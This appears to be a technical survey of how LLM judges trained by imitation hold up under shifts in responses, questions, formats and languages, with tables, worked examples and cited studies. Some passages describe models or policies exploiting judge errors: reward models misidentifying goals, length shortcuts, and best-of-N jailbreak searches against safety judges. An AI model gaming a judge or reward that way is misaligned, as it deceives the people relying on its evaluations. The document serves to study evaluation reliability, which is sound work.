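A teacher that varies its wording is a random expert, for which the bound shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n unless the expert's total reward hardly varies. Keeping only critiques whose verdict matches the label happens to solve this problem, because the filtered teacher always earns a reward of 1. However, the remaining condition, realizability, requires that the learner be able to represent the expert exactly. After filtering, the expert is a judge that never contradicts the label, and a model with 7 billion parameters probably can't represent that.

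Foster and colleagues' experiments show why this condition matters. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make imitation noticeably worse. But when a language model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, it fell further short of the expert as the series grew longer. They attribute this to the expert, which had to be more complex to handle longer sequences. Similarly, judging a long proof probably requires a more complex judge than judging a short answer.

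Theory on step-by-step reasoning also suggests that recorded critiques are useful. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a model that writes T tokens, the last of which is its answer. If the training data show every token, the number of examples needed does not depend on T. If they show only the answer, the number can grow in proportion to T for some classes of model. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) adds that a single model that fits all the training chains may still need more examples by a factor of log T. Training several models on resampled data and letting them vote on each token removes this factor.

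Both results assume realizability and a single correct chain for each prompt, which describes critiques poorly. They also don't count against verdict-only SFT as such, since a judge trained that way doesn't write the intermediate steps. Verdict-only SFT may instead fail because no one-step judge in the class is good enough.

### When the student cannot match the teacher

If the student can't represent the teacher, error can again grow with the length of the text, T. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the trained model with the best model in its class, measuring error by the squared Hellinger distance, a bounded distance between distributions over whole texts. Next-token training can multiply the best model's error by a factor proportional to T. A different estimator avoids this in principle, but it requires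 an impractical optimisation. Every objective that sums losses over tokens has the same weakness, including those that interactive methods such as DAgger use.

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this happens with unlimited data and no exposure bias. A model has one parameter, which must serve a common context and a rare one that occurs with probability 1/T. The best parameter value fits only the common context and gives an error of order 1/T. Maximum likelihood fits the rare context instead, because all T of its tokens add to the loss, and this makes the model worse on the common one. A small judge could likewise get worse at ordinary pairs by fitting long critiques of an unusual kind. For a simple class of models, Jiang and colleagues reduce the factor from T to √T. They also prove that, under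 a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can do better in general.

These are worst-case factors, and they multiply an error that may be tiny, though nobody knows its size for a real judge. If the best available student has an error of 0.0001, multiplying it by 300 gives only 0.03.

Noise in the teacher's text is a separate problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher that takes a corrupted action with probability η at each step, and a student that has to match the uncorrupted teacher. If the student learns only from recorded text, the number of examples it needs can grow like (1−η)^−T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At 1% noise, that factor is under 3 for 100 tokens but about 23,000 for 1,000. If the student writes the text and the noisy teacher supplies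 the action it would have taken at each step, the number of examples grows only polynomially with T.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers modulo 7, with a teacher corrupted 20% of the time, and on school mathematics, with a teacher sampling at a temperature of 4, which makes its text extremely random. Their interactive method did much better than SFT with both noisy teachers and about as well as SFT with clean ones. A strong model writing critiques is far less noisy than either noisy teacher, and filtering by verdict removes some of its errors, so the interactive method's advantage should be smaller for judges.

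Interaction may also help a student that is too small to copy its teacher. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires the student to represent only the teacher's value function. For a judge, this would be the chance that a partly written critique ends in the right verdict if the teacher finishes it. That could be much simpler to represent than the teacher's full distribution over wordings. On control tasks, the method beat both behaviour cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the student's network was much smaller than the teacher's. Viano and colleagues also prove that no method restricted to recorded data can succeed in general when the student meets only this weaker requirement.

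In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) measure labeling cost by the number of individual states an expert labels, rather than the number of whole sequences. By their analysis, if one bad step lowers the chance of a right verdict by at most 0.1, interactive labels are worth buying as long as each costs well under ten times as much as a recorded one.

All of this depends on the teacher giving good advice about text it would not have written. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which the teacher's guidance became less effective as the student's text grew longer, and sometimes reinforced repetitive or meaningless continuations. Unlike an expert driver, who can see that the car is off the road, a language model predicting the next token may not treat the earlier text as a mistake. If a critique contains a miscount,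 for example, the teacher may continue from the wrong number.

### New responses are outside the guarantees

Like the maximum-likelihood guarantee, Foster and colleagues' result does not cover responses from a new kind of model. If a judge is wrong on 2% of pairs like those in its training data, and a new model makes some kinds of pair up to ten times as common, the judge's error rate could rise to 20%. For kinds of pair that were never in the training data, the result puts no limit on the error rate. Having the judge write only a verdict does not help, because this calculation already assumes T = 1.

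Only the third premise of the classical worry therefore clearly applies to judges, namely that good performance on familiar inputs does not guarantee good performance on unfamiliar ones. The squared dependence on length does not apply when only the verdict counts, and the risk of errors compounding within a critique depends on how well the student can match its teacher.

The original argument applies most closely to a judge that supplies rewards, because the judge's errors help create the unfamiliar inputs. DAgger's remedy applies directly. Developers can collect responses from the model in training, have people label them, and retrain the judge on the enlarged dataset. Recoverability then means that a later judge can train out a fault that an earlier one rewarded. This works only if the labellers can recognise the fault, which becomes harder as the model learns to write answers that look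 right.

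## Judging responses, questions and formats that were not in training

No theorem limits a judge's error rate on kinds of input that its training data lacked, so only experiments can show how much accuracy it loses there. For the album pair from earlier, several things could change between training and use:

- **Responses.** A newer model may replace the rambling essay with a tidy calculation that contains one slip.
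- **Questions.** The next user may ask about a contract or a proof.
- **Format.** A judge that learned to compare two responses may have to rate one, or assess accuracy and style separately.
- **Language.** The same exchange may take place in Basque.
- **Adversarial pressure.** Someone may search for responses that the judge gets wrong.

A fall in accuracy on responses, questions or formats that were not in training doesn't by itself show that imitation is the cause. The new pairs may be harder, in which case an untrained model will also do worse on them. Or any training on narrow data may cause the same fall, and then models trained by other methods will lose accuracy too. Few experiments include both comparisons.

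### Responses from stronger models

Singh and colleagues made both comparisons. They sorted language models into a weak and a strong group by how often they solved competition mathematics problems on the first attempt. The weak models, which included Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The strong models, which included Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. The weak group represents the models available when a developer trains a judge, and the strong group represents those released later.

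Singh and colleagues trained three base models as judges on 70,000 response pairs from either the weak or the strong set. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same model, and both sets used the same questions. The judges were trained with SFT, DPO (which trains on a right and a wrong judgment of the same pair) or an equal mixture of the two losses. All three recipes used the same inputs, and GPT-4o wrote all the judgments.

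The table gives consistent accuracy, for which guessing scores about 25%, on questions that were not in the training data.

| Base model and training | Trained on weak, tested on weak | Trained on weak, tested on strong | Trained on strong, tested on weak | Trained on strong, tested on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 40.9% |
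| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Singh and colleagues summarise such scores with four differences. For Ministral-8B trained with both losses, they are:

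- *FutureProof*, the weak-trained judge's accuracy on strong responses minus its accuracy on weak ones: 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46 points.
- *RefreshAdvantage*, the gain on strong responses from training on strong responses instead of weak ones: 60.86 − 53.26 = 7.60 points.
- *BackCompatibility*, the effect of the same switch on weak responses: 58.82 − 56.72 = 2.10 points.
- *CompatibilityShift*, the strong-trained judge's accuracy on weak responses minus its accuracy on strong ones: 58.82 − 60.86 = −2.04 points.

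All nine judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on strong responses instead improved performance on strong responses for all nine combinations of base model and training recipe, by 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT and by 4.0 to 7.6 points with the two recipes that included DPO. (The paper's text attributes the 7.6-point gain to Mistral-24B with DPO alone, but that judge gained 4.4 points according to the paper's scores.) The judges trained on strong responses could also replace those trained on weak ones with little loss on weak responses, where they scored at most 3.3 points lower and sometimes higher.

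The untrained base models also did worse on strong responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points and 3.5 on average. The average drop was 3.0 points for SFT, 3.4 for DPO and 4.3 for both together. Most of the FutureProof drop is therefore probably due to the pairs being harder to judge, since a strong model's wrong solution may look more like a right one.

Difficulty can't explain everything, though, because eight of the nine strong-trained judges did better on strong responses than on weak ones. RefreshAdvantage and BackCompatibility each compare two judges on the same pairs, so subtracting the second from the first cancels out any difference in difficulty between weak and strong pairs. The result is the combined advantage that the two judges have on the kind of response they trained on. It averages 3.4 points for SFT, 5.7 for DPO and 6.4 for both.

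By this measure, judges trained only by imitation were the least tied to their training responses, but they had also learned less. On strong responses, the Mistral-24B judge trained on strong responses reached 47.7% with SFT and 71.1% with both losses, so a developer would choose the judge trained with both, even though it depends more on fresh data.

An outdated judge can still be far more accurate than an untrained one. Training Mistral-24B with DPO on weak responses raised its accuracy by 27.8 points on weak responses and 27.3 points on strong ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over to the strong ones.

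Singh and colleagues also updated the weak-trained DPO judges with one more pass over strong responses, and they recommend this as a balanced compromise. The updated judges performed more evenly on the two kinds of response, but on new questions their accuracy on strong responses rose by only 3.3 points for Llama and 0.7 for Mistral, and did not rise for Ministral. All three remained about four points below judges trained on strong responses from the start.

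The shift mattered less outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to psychology, the weak-trained judges lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on strong responses.

These results may understate the problem for judges of open-ended text. Human preferences might change, for example if people come to dislike a style they used to reward, but all the labels in this study record whether the final answer was correct, which stays fixed. The study also paired responses from the same model, which removed most differences in style within a pair. Judges often compare responses from different models, where an unfamiliar style could help or hurt one side.

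### Questions that were not in training

To test the effect of new questions, Singh and colleagues compared two sets of new responses from the same kind of generator. One set answered questions from the judge's training data, and the other answered questions that were not in that data.

In mathematics, the judges were less accurate on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons (three base models, three recipes and two kinds of response). In the other, they were 0.6 points more accurate. The untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 1.7 points, so the new questions were not much harder.

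Judges trained with SFT alone dropped the least on new questions in five of the six groups that shared a base model and a kind of response. Their scores changed by between a 0.6-point gain and a 4.7-point drop, while judges trained with both SFT and DPO dropped by 4.7 to 10.2 points. The strong-trained Mistral-24B judge with SFT and DPO dropped the most, from 81.3% on familiar questions to 71.1% on new ones, but it still scored far above its SFT-only counterpart, which scored 47.7%.

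Singh and colleagues didn't look for the reason, but memorization is a plausible one. A judge trained on critiques of a problem may have memorized that the answer is 6 and just check for it. That helps when the same questions come up again, such as when a developer runs a fixed benchmark on every new model. But a test on familiar questions can overstate a judge's accuracy on new ones by up to ten points.

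Imitation is again a poor explanation for the drop in performance on material that was not in training, because adding a contrast between right and wrong judgments usually made the drop larger. The training methods that taught the judge more about its training questions also taught it more that didn't transfer.

### New formats and instructions

Early models trained as judges performed poorly when the format changed. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges from 2023 on one another's test sets. Each had done well on its own test set. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM scored 82.4% on its own pairwise test, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. Prometheus, trained only to rate single responses, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference ratings on its own test, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.

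When JudgeLM and Prometheus swapped formats, JudgeLM's ratings correlated at only 0.40 with the reference ratings on Prometheus's test, and Prometheus's accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs was 24.6%. Much of Prometheus's failure came from the format. When Huang and colleagues had it rate the two responses in each pair separately and then compared the ratings, its accuracy rose to 54.2%.

A new dataset in a familiar format reduced performance much less. Auto-J, which was trained on both comparisons and ratings, scored 72.2% on the test set of another judge, PandaLM, which itself scored 69.0%.

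Some of the judges had also stopped following instructions. Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, but both kept to their old output format. Telling Auto-J to check specifically for factual errors barely changed its accuracy on question answering, which was 59.6% with its usual prompt and 58.3% with the new one. The same kind of change raised Auto-J's accuracy in comparing responses for safety from 71.8% to 86.9%.

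Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a classifier for one task. They tested this by training three models on the same data. The first generated its verdict as text, the second used the same base model with a new output layer that could only choose a class, and the third was DeBERTa, a classifier about one-twentieth the size. On JudgeLM's test they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. Their verdicts were also much more similar to one another than to GPT-4's.

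This makes it unlikely that judges generalize poorly because they generate text. But all three models learned to reproduce recorded verdicts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of imitation from that of narrow training data.

Later work on charts suggests that judges fail on unfamiliar formats because their training data is narrow. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, trained ChartJudge-2B, a judge with 2 billion parameters, to evaluate descriptions of charts and answers to questions about them. Versions trained only on comparisons could not rate single responses, and versions trained only on ratings could not compare responses. Averaging the weights of the two versions restored much of the ability each had lost, which suggests that the two skills are compatible.

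LLaVA-Critic-7B, a specialised judge of responses about images, fell from 76.8% to 0% when a prompt asked it to assess two criteria at once. It had stopped producing output in the required form, so its score doesn't measure whether it could tell good responses from bad. The drop has little to do with judge training, since LLaVA-Next, a related general-purpose model without that training, fell from 72.1% to 0.9%. Training ChartJudge-2B's base model on 2,827 examples with two criteria raised its accuracy on such prompts from 22.2% to 46.9%.

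Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to another judge. Huang and colleagues estimated a judge's confidence from how concentrated its next-token probabilities were compared with those of its base model, then sent the half of the cases with the lowest confidence to GPT-4. With JudgeLM as the first judge, average performance over four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. The method depends on having a better judge available and on the trained judge being less confident when it is wrong.

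### New languages, subjects and standards

In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri trained language models to rate responses in English, Spanish and Basque. The training data came from a collection of responses, ratings and explanations written by GPT-4. One test set, RECON, was built in almost the same way, with GPT-4o writing a response to fit each rating. The other, FLASK, contained ordinary model responses that people had rated.

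The table shows the correlation between the reference ratings and those of two judges based on Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque.

| Judge and test | English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B on RECON, before → after SFT | 0.53 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.46 → 0.74 |
| 8B on FLASK, before → after SFT | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| 70B on RECON, before → after SFT | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.71 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
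| 70B on FLASK, before → after SFT | 0.59 → 0.44 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.34 |

SFT helped the small judge everywhere, although its English and Spanish ratings on FLASK moved further from human ratings in absolute terms. The large (70B) judge improved on RECON but got worse on FLASK in all three languages. A developer who tested only on RECON would have chosen the fine-tuned 70B judge, even though the version without fine-tuning was clearly better on FLASK.

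Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model lacked the knowledge to rate responses reliably and so had more to gain, whereas the large model could already do the task. With each pass over the training data, the large model gave more responses the top rating of 5. It came to agree slightly more with people on conciseness and readability, but less on factuality and logical correctness.

Language seems to have been the smaller obstacle. Training on English alone raised the average correlation for three 8B models on RECON from 0.47 to 0.66 in Spanish and from 0.57 to 0.64 in Basque. FLASK differed from the training data in its responses and in whose ratings set the standard. Copying GPT-4's ratings could explain part of the decline, since an accurate copy would keep GPT-4's standard even where people disagreed with it. But Zubiaga and colleagues didn't train a judge by any other method,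 and a reward-based judge trained on the same labels might have declined too.

Training a judge on one subject can also weaken an ability the base model had on another. Laskar and colleagues tested ChartJudge-2B on descriptions of molecule images, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Training on charts lowered the model's accuracy on these descriptions from 80.3% to 49.5%, while raising its accuracy on one set of chart questions from 54.0% to 61.7%. This study, too, did not include a judge trained by another method.

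SFT does not always have this effect. For *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, trained a general 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on verdicts alone, using more than 100,000 image-related preference pairs in 25 languages. On a separate benchmark, the trained model did 14% better than the original model prompted for a verdict and 10% better than the original prompted for reasons as well. The benchmark had the same languages and pairwise format as the training data, so the shift was milder than going from charts to molecules. The training data were also far more varied.

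Models that were never trained as judges have trouble with some languages too. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 70.5% in Italian and 62.0% in Kazakh, while GPT-5 scored between 80.6% and 82.5% in every language. Weak coverage of a language in the base model can therefore produce a gap even without training to imitate an evaluator.

### Responses that mislead the judge

Unlike the tests so far, LLMBar, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues used, includes responses chosen to fool the judge. In its four adversarial sets, the worse response looks better, for example because it is more fluent or more detailed. The four judges from 2023 scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, where guessing would have scored 50%, and between 53% and 70% on LLMBar's ordinary pairs.

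A judge that scores 20% on adversarial pairs is relying on a feature that favors the worse response four times out of five. Training on preference labels can cause this, because the labels don't record why a response was preferred. GPT-4 scored 64% to 77% on the adversarial sets, but it was also a much larger model, so its higher scores don't show how training affected the smaller ones.

DeBERTa, the small classifier, also scored below 50% on three of the four sets, which again suggests that writing critiques isn't necessary for the failure. Judge training isn't necessary either, since the model in the OffsetBias experiment by Liu and colleagues did worse than guessing on such pairs even before judge training. Imitation then increased this weakness or slightly reduced it, depending on the teacher.

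The danger is greater when someone searches for misleading responses, as in tests of whether a chatbot can be tricked into giving harmful help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined four safety judges on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample in which humans had labeled half the responses harmful and half harmless, the judges' accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much for one judge, JailJudge. Its score for ranking harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

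These figures understate how well the judges would perform in ordinary use. To save money, the researchers had people label only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and kept harmless responses that the other judge had misclassified. The labellers also counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not work. A judge with a stricter definition of harm would differ from some of those labels even if it applied its own definition correctly.

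More generally, an attack can search for the judge's mistakes. One of the five, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as a success if the judge flags even one response. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. If all 10,000 responses are harmless, it will flag about ten, and the attack will almost certainly appear to succeed. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after correction for false alarms.

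Adding more judges had limited benefit because they tended to make the same mistakes. One judge was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% when the other three were all wrong. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that an attack worked.

The study did not compare training methods, so it can't show that imitation caused these errors. A search will find the mistakes of any imperfect judge, however it was trained, and a low error rate on ordinary responses gives little protection against thousands of attempts.

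### When the model is better than its judge

Even without an attacker, a judge becomes less useful as the models it evaluates overtake it. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 plus ten more. Model A agrees with the key on 95 questions and model B on only 90, so the better model looks worse. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that the better model always scores lower when the questions have two possible answers and both models are right wherever the judge is right.

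A natural remedy is to use a few human labels to correct a large number of cheap verdicts. Let a human label or a verdict be 1 for an acceptable response and 0 otherwise. The developer collects verdicts on N responses, and both verdicts and human labels on a further n. The corrected estimate of the model's success rate is

(average verdict on the N responses) + (average of human label − verdict on the n responses).

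The second term estimates and removes the judge's bias, so the result is right on average even if the judge is too generous. The result still varies from sample to sample, and the question is how many human labels the judge's verdicts save.

Dorner and colleagues show that, for yes/no scores sampled at random, no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

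where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels on the evaluated model's responses. If ρ is 0, the verdicts are worthless for this purpose. If ρ² is 0.5, each human label is worth two, however many verdicts the developer collects.

The main result is that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Such a judge can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed.

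Suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks, and a judge catches all ten failures but wrongly rejects ten of the successes. The judge is right on 90 of the 100 tasks, but half of the 20 failures it reports are its own mistakes. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 human labels with unlimited judge verdicts give about as precise an estimate as 180 human labels alone. Despite the judge's 90% agreement, its errors are as common as the failures it is supposed to count, because the model rarely fails.

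The savings in practice were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues used strong 2024 models as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPT-4 as the judge on a set of chatbot comparisons. With yes/no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded two only when the judge evaluated Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two for models close to or above the judge's level.

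The proof doesn't depend on imitation, so it also applies to crowdworkers who make too many mistakes. The result concerns estimates of a model's average score, so it doesn't limit how useful a judge can be for choosing among candidate answers or supplying rewards. It also explains why a fixed judge becomes less useful for estimating average scores over time, even if new responses are no harder for it to evaluate. The judge's accuracy stays the same while the models' success rates rise, and the bound applies once those rates exceed the judge's accuracy.

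The limit is less strict when judging is much easier than answering, or when a developer has plenty of data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, its verdicts could replace at most three-quarters of the human labels needed for the corrected estimate.

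## What a preference label says about the reason behind it

A judge can cope with responses from a new model if it has learned a rule that still holds for them, but a preference label doesn't state any rule. If someone labelling the album pair preferred "4" to the essay, the "reason" for that preference could mean any of three things:

- The cause, which is whatever feature made this person choose "4". Perhaps it was shorter, and the person had 40 more pairs to get through.
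- The explanation, which is what the person would say if asked, such as "the essay gets the total wrong".
- The standard, which is what makes one response better under the judging criteria. The question has a correct answer, and "4" gives it.

In this example, the label is correct and the explanation agrees with the standard, but the person chose the short response without checking the sum. On another pair, where the short response is wrong, the same person would choose the wrong response and might still defend the choice plausibly. Developers want a judge to learn the standard, but the labels reflect whatever actually caused the person's choice.

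### How well people know their own reasons

Developers could ask annotators to explain their choices, but the explanations would help most if annotators knew what had caused those choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often don't know this. *Stranger than Fiction* recounts their best-known study, in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair furthest to their right, but did not mention position when asked for their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also cite an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views. The students' attitudes shifted, but they reported having held the new attitudes a week earlier.

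Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by applying a general theory about what causes such choices. The explanation is right when the real influence was noticeable and a plausible cause, and wrong otherwise.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one supporting experiment found evidence that people could report them. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson with Ericsson and Simon (1984), who defended verbal reports as a valuable source of data.

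Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately people can report what drove their choices in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. For the average participant, the two correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Many participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen all those choices. If participants had merely applied general theories about how people choose, the observers should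 have done about as well.

These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Morris and colleagues showed the attributes on the screen and then asked about those same attributes. In the stocking study, no one listed position as a factor. An annotator comparing two long responses falls between these cases, and can probably report checking a fact more reliably than being swayed by order or formatting.

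An explanation that misstates the annotator's reason for a choice can still be good training data. If the annotator picked "4" because it was short but gave the correct sum as the reason, the explanation still describes the standard the judge needs to learn. The risk comes from pairs where the annotator chose the wrong answer and defended it just as confidently.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

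Suppose the longer response wins in 80% of a judge's training pairs. The rule "longer is better" then scores 80% on new pairs from the same source. If the next generation of models pads its wrong answers, so that the longer response wins only 20% of the time, the rule scores 20%.

Suppose the longer response wins in every training pair, and two judges output only verdicts, one choosing by quality and the other by length. On each training pair, both judges give the recorded verdict the same probability, p.

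- In SFT, both have a loss of −log p.
- In reinforcement learning, both earn a reward of 1 equally often.
- In DPO, both give the preferred judgment the same probability, so they have the same loss.
- A scalar reward model learns from the difference between two scores. One model that scores quality and another that scores length can produce the same difference on every training pair, and so the same loss.

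No objective that uses only these labels can distinguish the two rules, and more pairs of the same kind won't help. The methods may still produce models that follow different rules in practice, because each starts from a pretrained model that learns some rules more easily than others. Experiments that plant a misleading pattern in the labels, like the one by Ye and colleagues, measure this tendency.

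The strict form of the argument does not apply to training on critiques, because a critique that works through the sum contains information that the label lacks. In this respect, imitating good critiques has an advantage over fitting a reward model to labels.

A correlation of 80% is a different matter from one of 100%. In 1,000 training pairs there are 200 exceptions, and a judge that could recognise quality perfectly would get them all right and have a lower loss than one that used length. The exceptions are much less useful to a judge that recognises quality imperfectly. Say its reading of the content identifies the better response 75% of the time, whichever response is longer. When the content points to the shorter response, the probability that the longer one is nevertheless better is

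(0.8 × 0.25) / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 57%.

The judge that minimises its errors on this data therefore picks the longer response every time, even when its reading of the content favours the shorter one. It scores 80%, compared with 75% for relying on content. After the correlation reverses, it scores 20%, while relying on content would still score 75%. Training worked correctly, because length predicted those labels better than content did.

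### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, this problem is known as causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive by copying an expert, and its camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the expert's braking well from the light alone. When the network controls the car, it fails, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to detect pedestrians instead, and drives better.

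De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in several simple control tasks and video games by showing the learner its previous action. In Pong, the learner that saw its previous action predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse. They also cite a driving simulation in which a learner that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). A learner can therefore be more accurate on held-out examples from the same source and still perform worse.

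In judging, as in driving, a feature can predict the expert's choice without having caused it. The driving problem is so severe because braking also turns on the brake light, which creates feedback. Choosing a response doesn't make it longer, so a judge that only grades fixed responses lacks this feedback.

De Haan and colleagues propose intervening, for instance by switching the light on and seeing whether the expert brakes. They train one network to act on any subset of the input features. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, each a hypothesis about what the expert responds to. They then query the expert only in the situations where these hypotheses disagree most, which took far fewer queries than DAgger. The equivalent for a judge would be to pad the answer "4" with two accurate paragraphs about the band and ask people again. If people still prefer it, brevity wasn't the cause. But text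 doesn't divide neatly into features, and developers can only vary the features they think of.

The problem persists in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews later cases and concludes that each has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious remedy of asking the expert again. It also notes that one earlier work attributed the problem to distribution shift rather than causal confusion. The two explanations are hard to separate for judges, because a shortcut does no harm until the inputs change.

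Learning a reward from preferences can also lead to causal confusion; *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the result reward confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons per task. In an itch-scratching task, the learned reward correctly predicted 92.8% of held-out preferences, but a robot trained to maximise it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% for one trained on the true reward. In a task that required reaching a target, the learned reward correctly predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences, and the success rates were 10.0% with the learned reward and 82.7% with the true one.

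A third task, feeding a patient with a spoon, shows how this can happen. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. Both measures fall as the spoon approaches from the front, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

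Noisy labels can't explain these failures, because Tien and colleagues computed the preferences from the true reward. However, their networks had no pretrained knowledge of what feeding someone involves, and reinforcement learning pushed the robots towards the movements that the reward model misjudged. A language model that ranks a fixed set of responses should be less prone to both problems.

### Right verdicts from unsound critiques

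Developers usually check only the verdict of a judge that writes critiques, even though the critiques seem to offer a way to check its reasons. Suppose that 60% of a judge's critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other 40% are unsound and end in a guess that is right half the time. The judge's accuracy is then 60% + 20% = 80%, and a quarter of its right verdicts (20 out of 80) follow unsound critiques.

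Under the same assumptions, if a judge has accuracy *a*, a fraction (1 − *a*)/*a* of its correct verdicts rest on unsound critiques. This fraction is 43% at 70% accuracy and 11% at 90%.

In this example, filtering the training data by verdict raises the share of sound critiques from 60% to 75%, and SFT then trains the model to imitate the unsound 25% as closely as the rest. The filter is stricter if the judge has to do more than choose once between two options. If the judge had to give a rating from 1 to 5, a guess would match the label a fifth of the time, and about 12% of the retained critiques would be unsound. If the judge instead had to choose correctly between the two options in both orders of presentation, the figure would be 14%, assuming the two guesses are independent.

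Unsound critiques that follow a shortcut are harder to filter out than guesses. If the 40% of critiques that are unsound all favor the longer response, and the longer response is right 80% of the time, then 32 of every 100 judgments are unsound and pass the filter. Accuracy rises to 92%, and 35% of the right verdicts rest on unsound critiques. Swapping the order of the responses no longer helps, since the longer response is the same in either order. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think the second judge was better than the first. Finding the problem requires reading the critiques or testing the judge on pairs where the shorter response is right.

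### What 256 labels repaired

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 open-weight models on 14 datasets to find out whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict lacks the information for the right one. Their main test used 50 generative judges and the adversarial pairs from LLMBar, on which Huang and colleagues' trained judges did worse than guessing. The 50 judges' verdicts matched the human label 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders of each pair.

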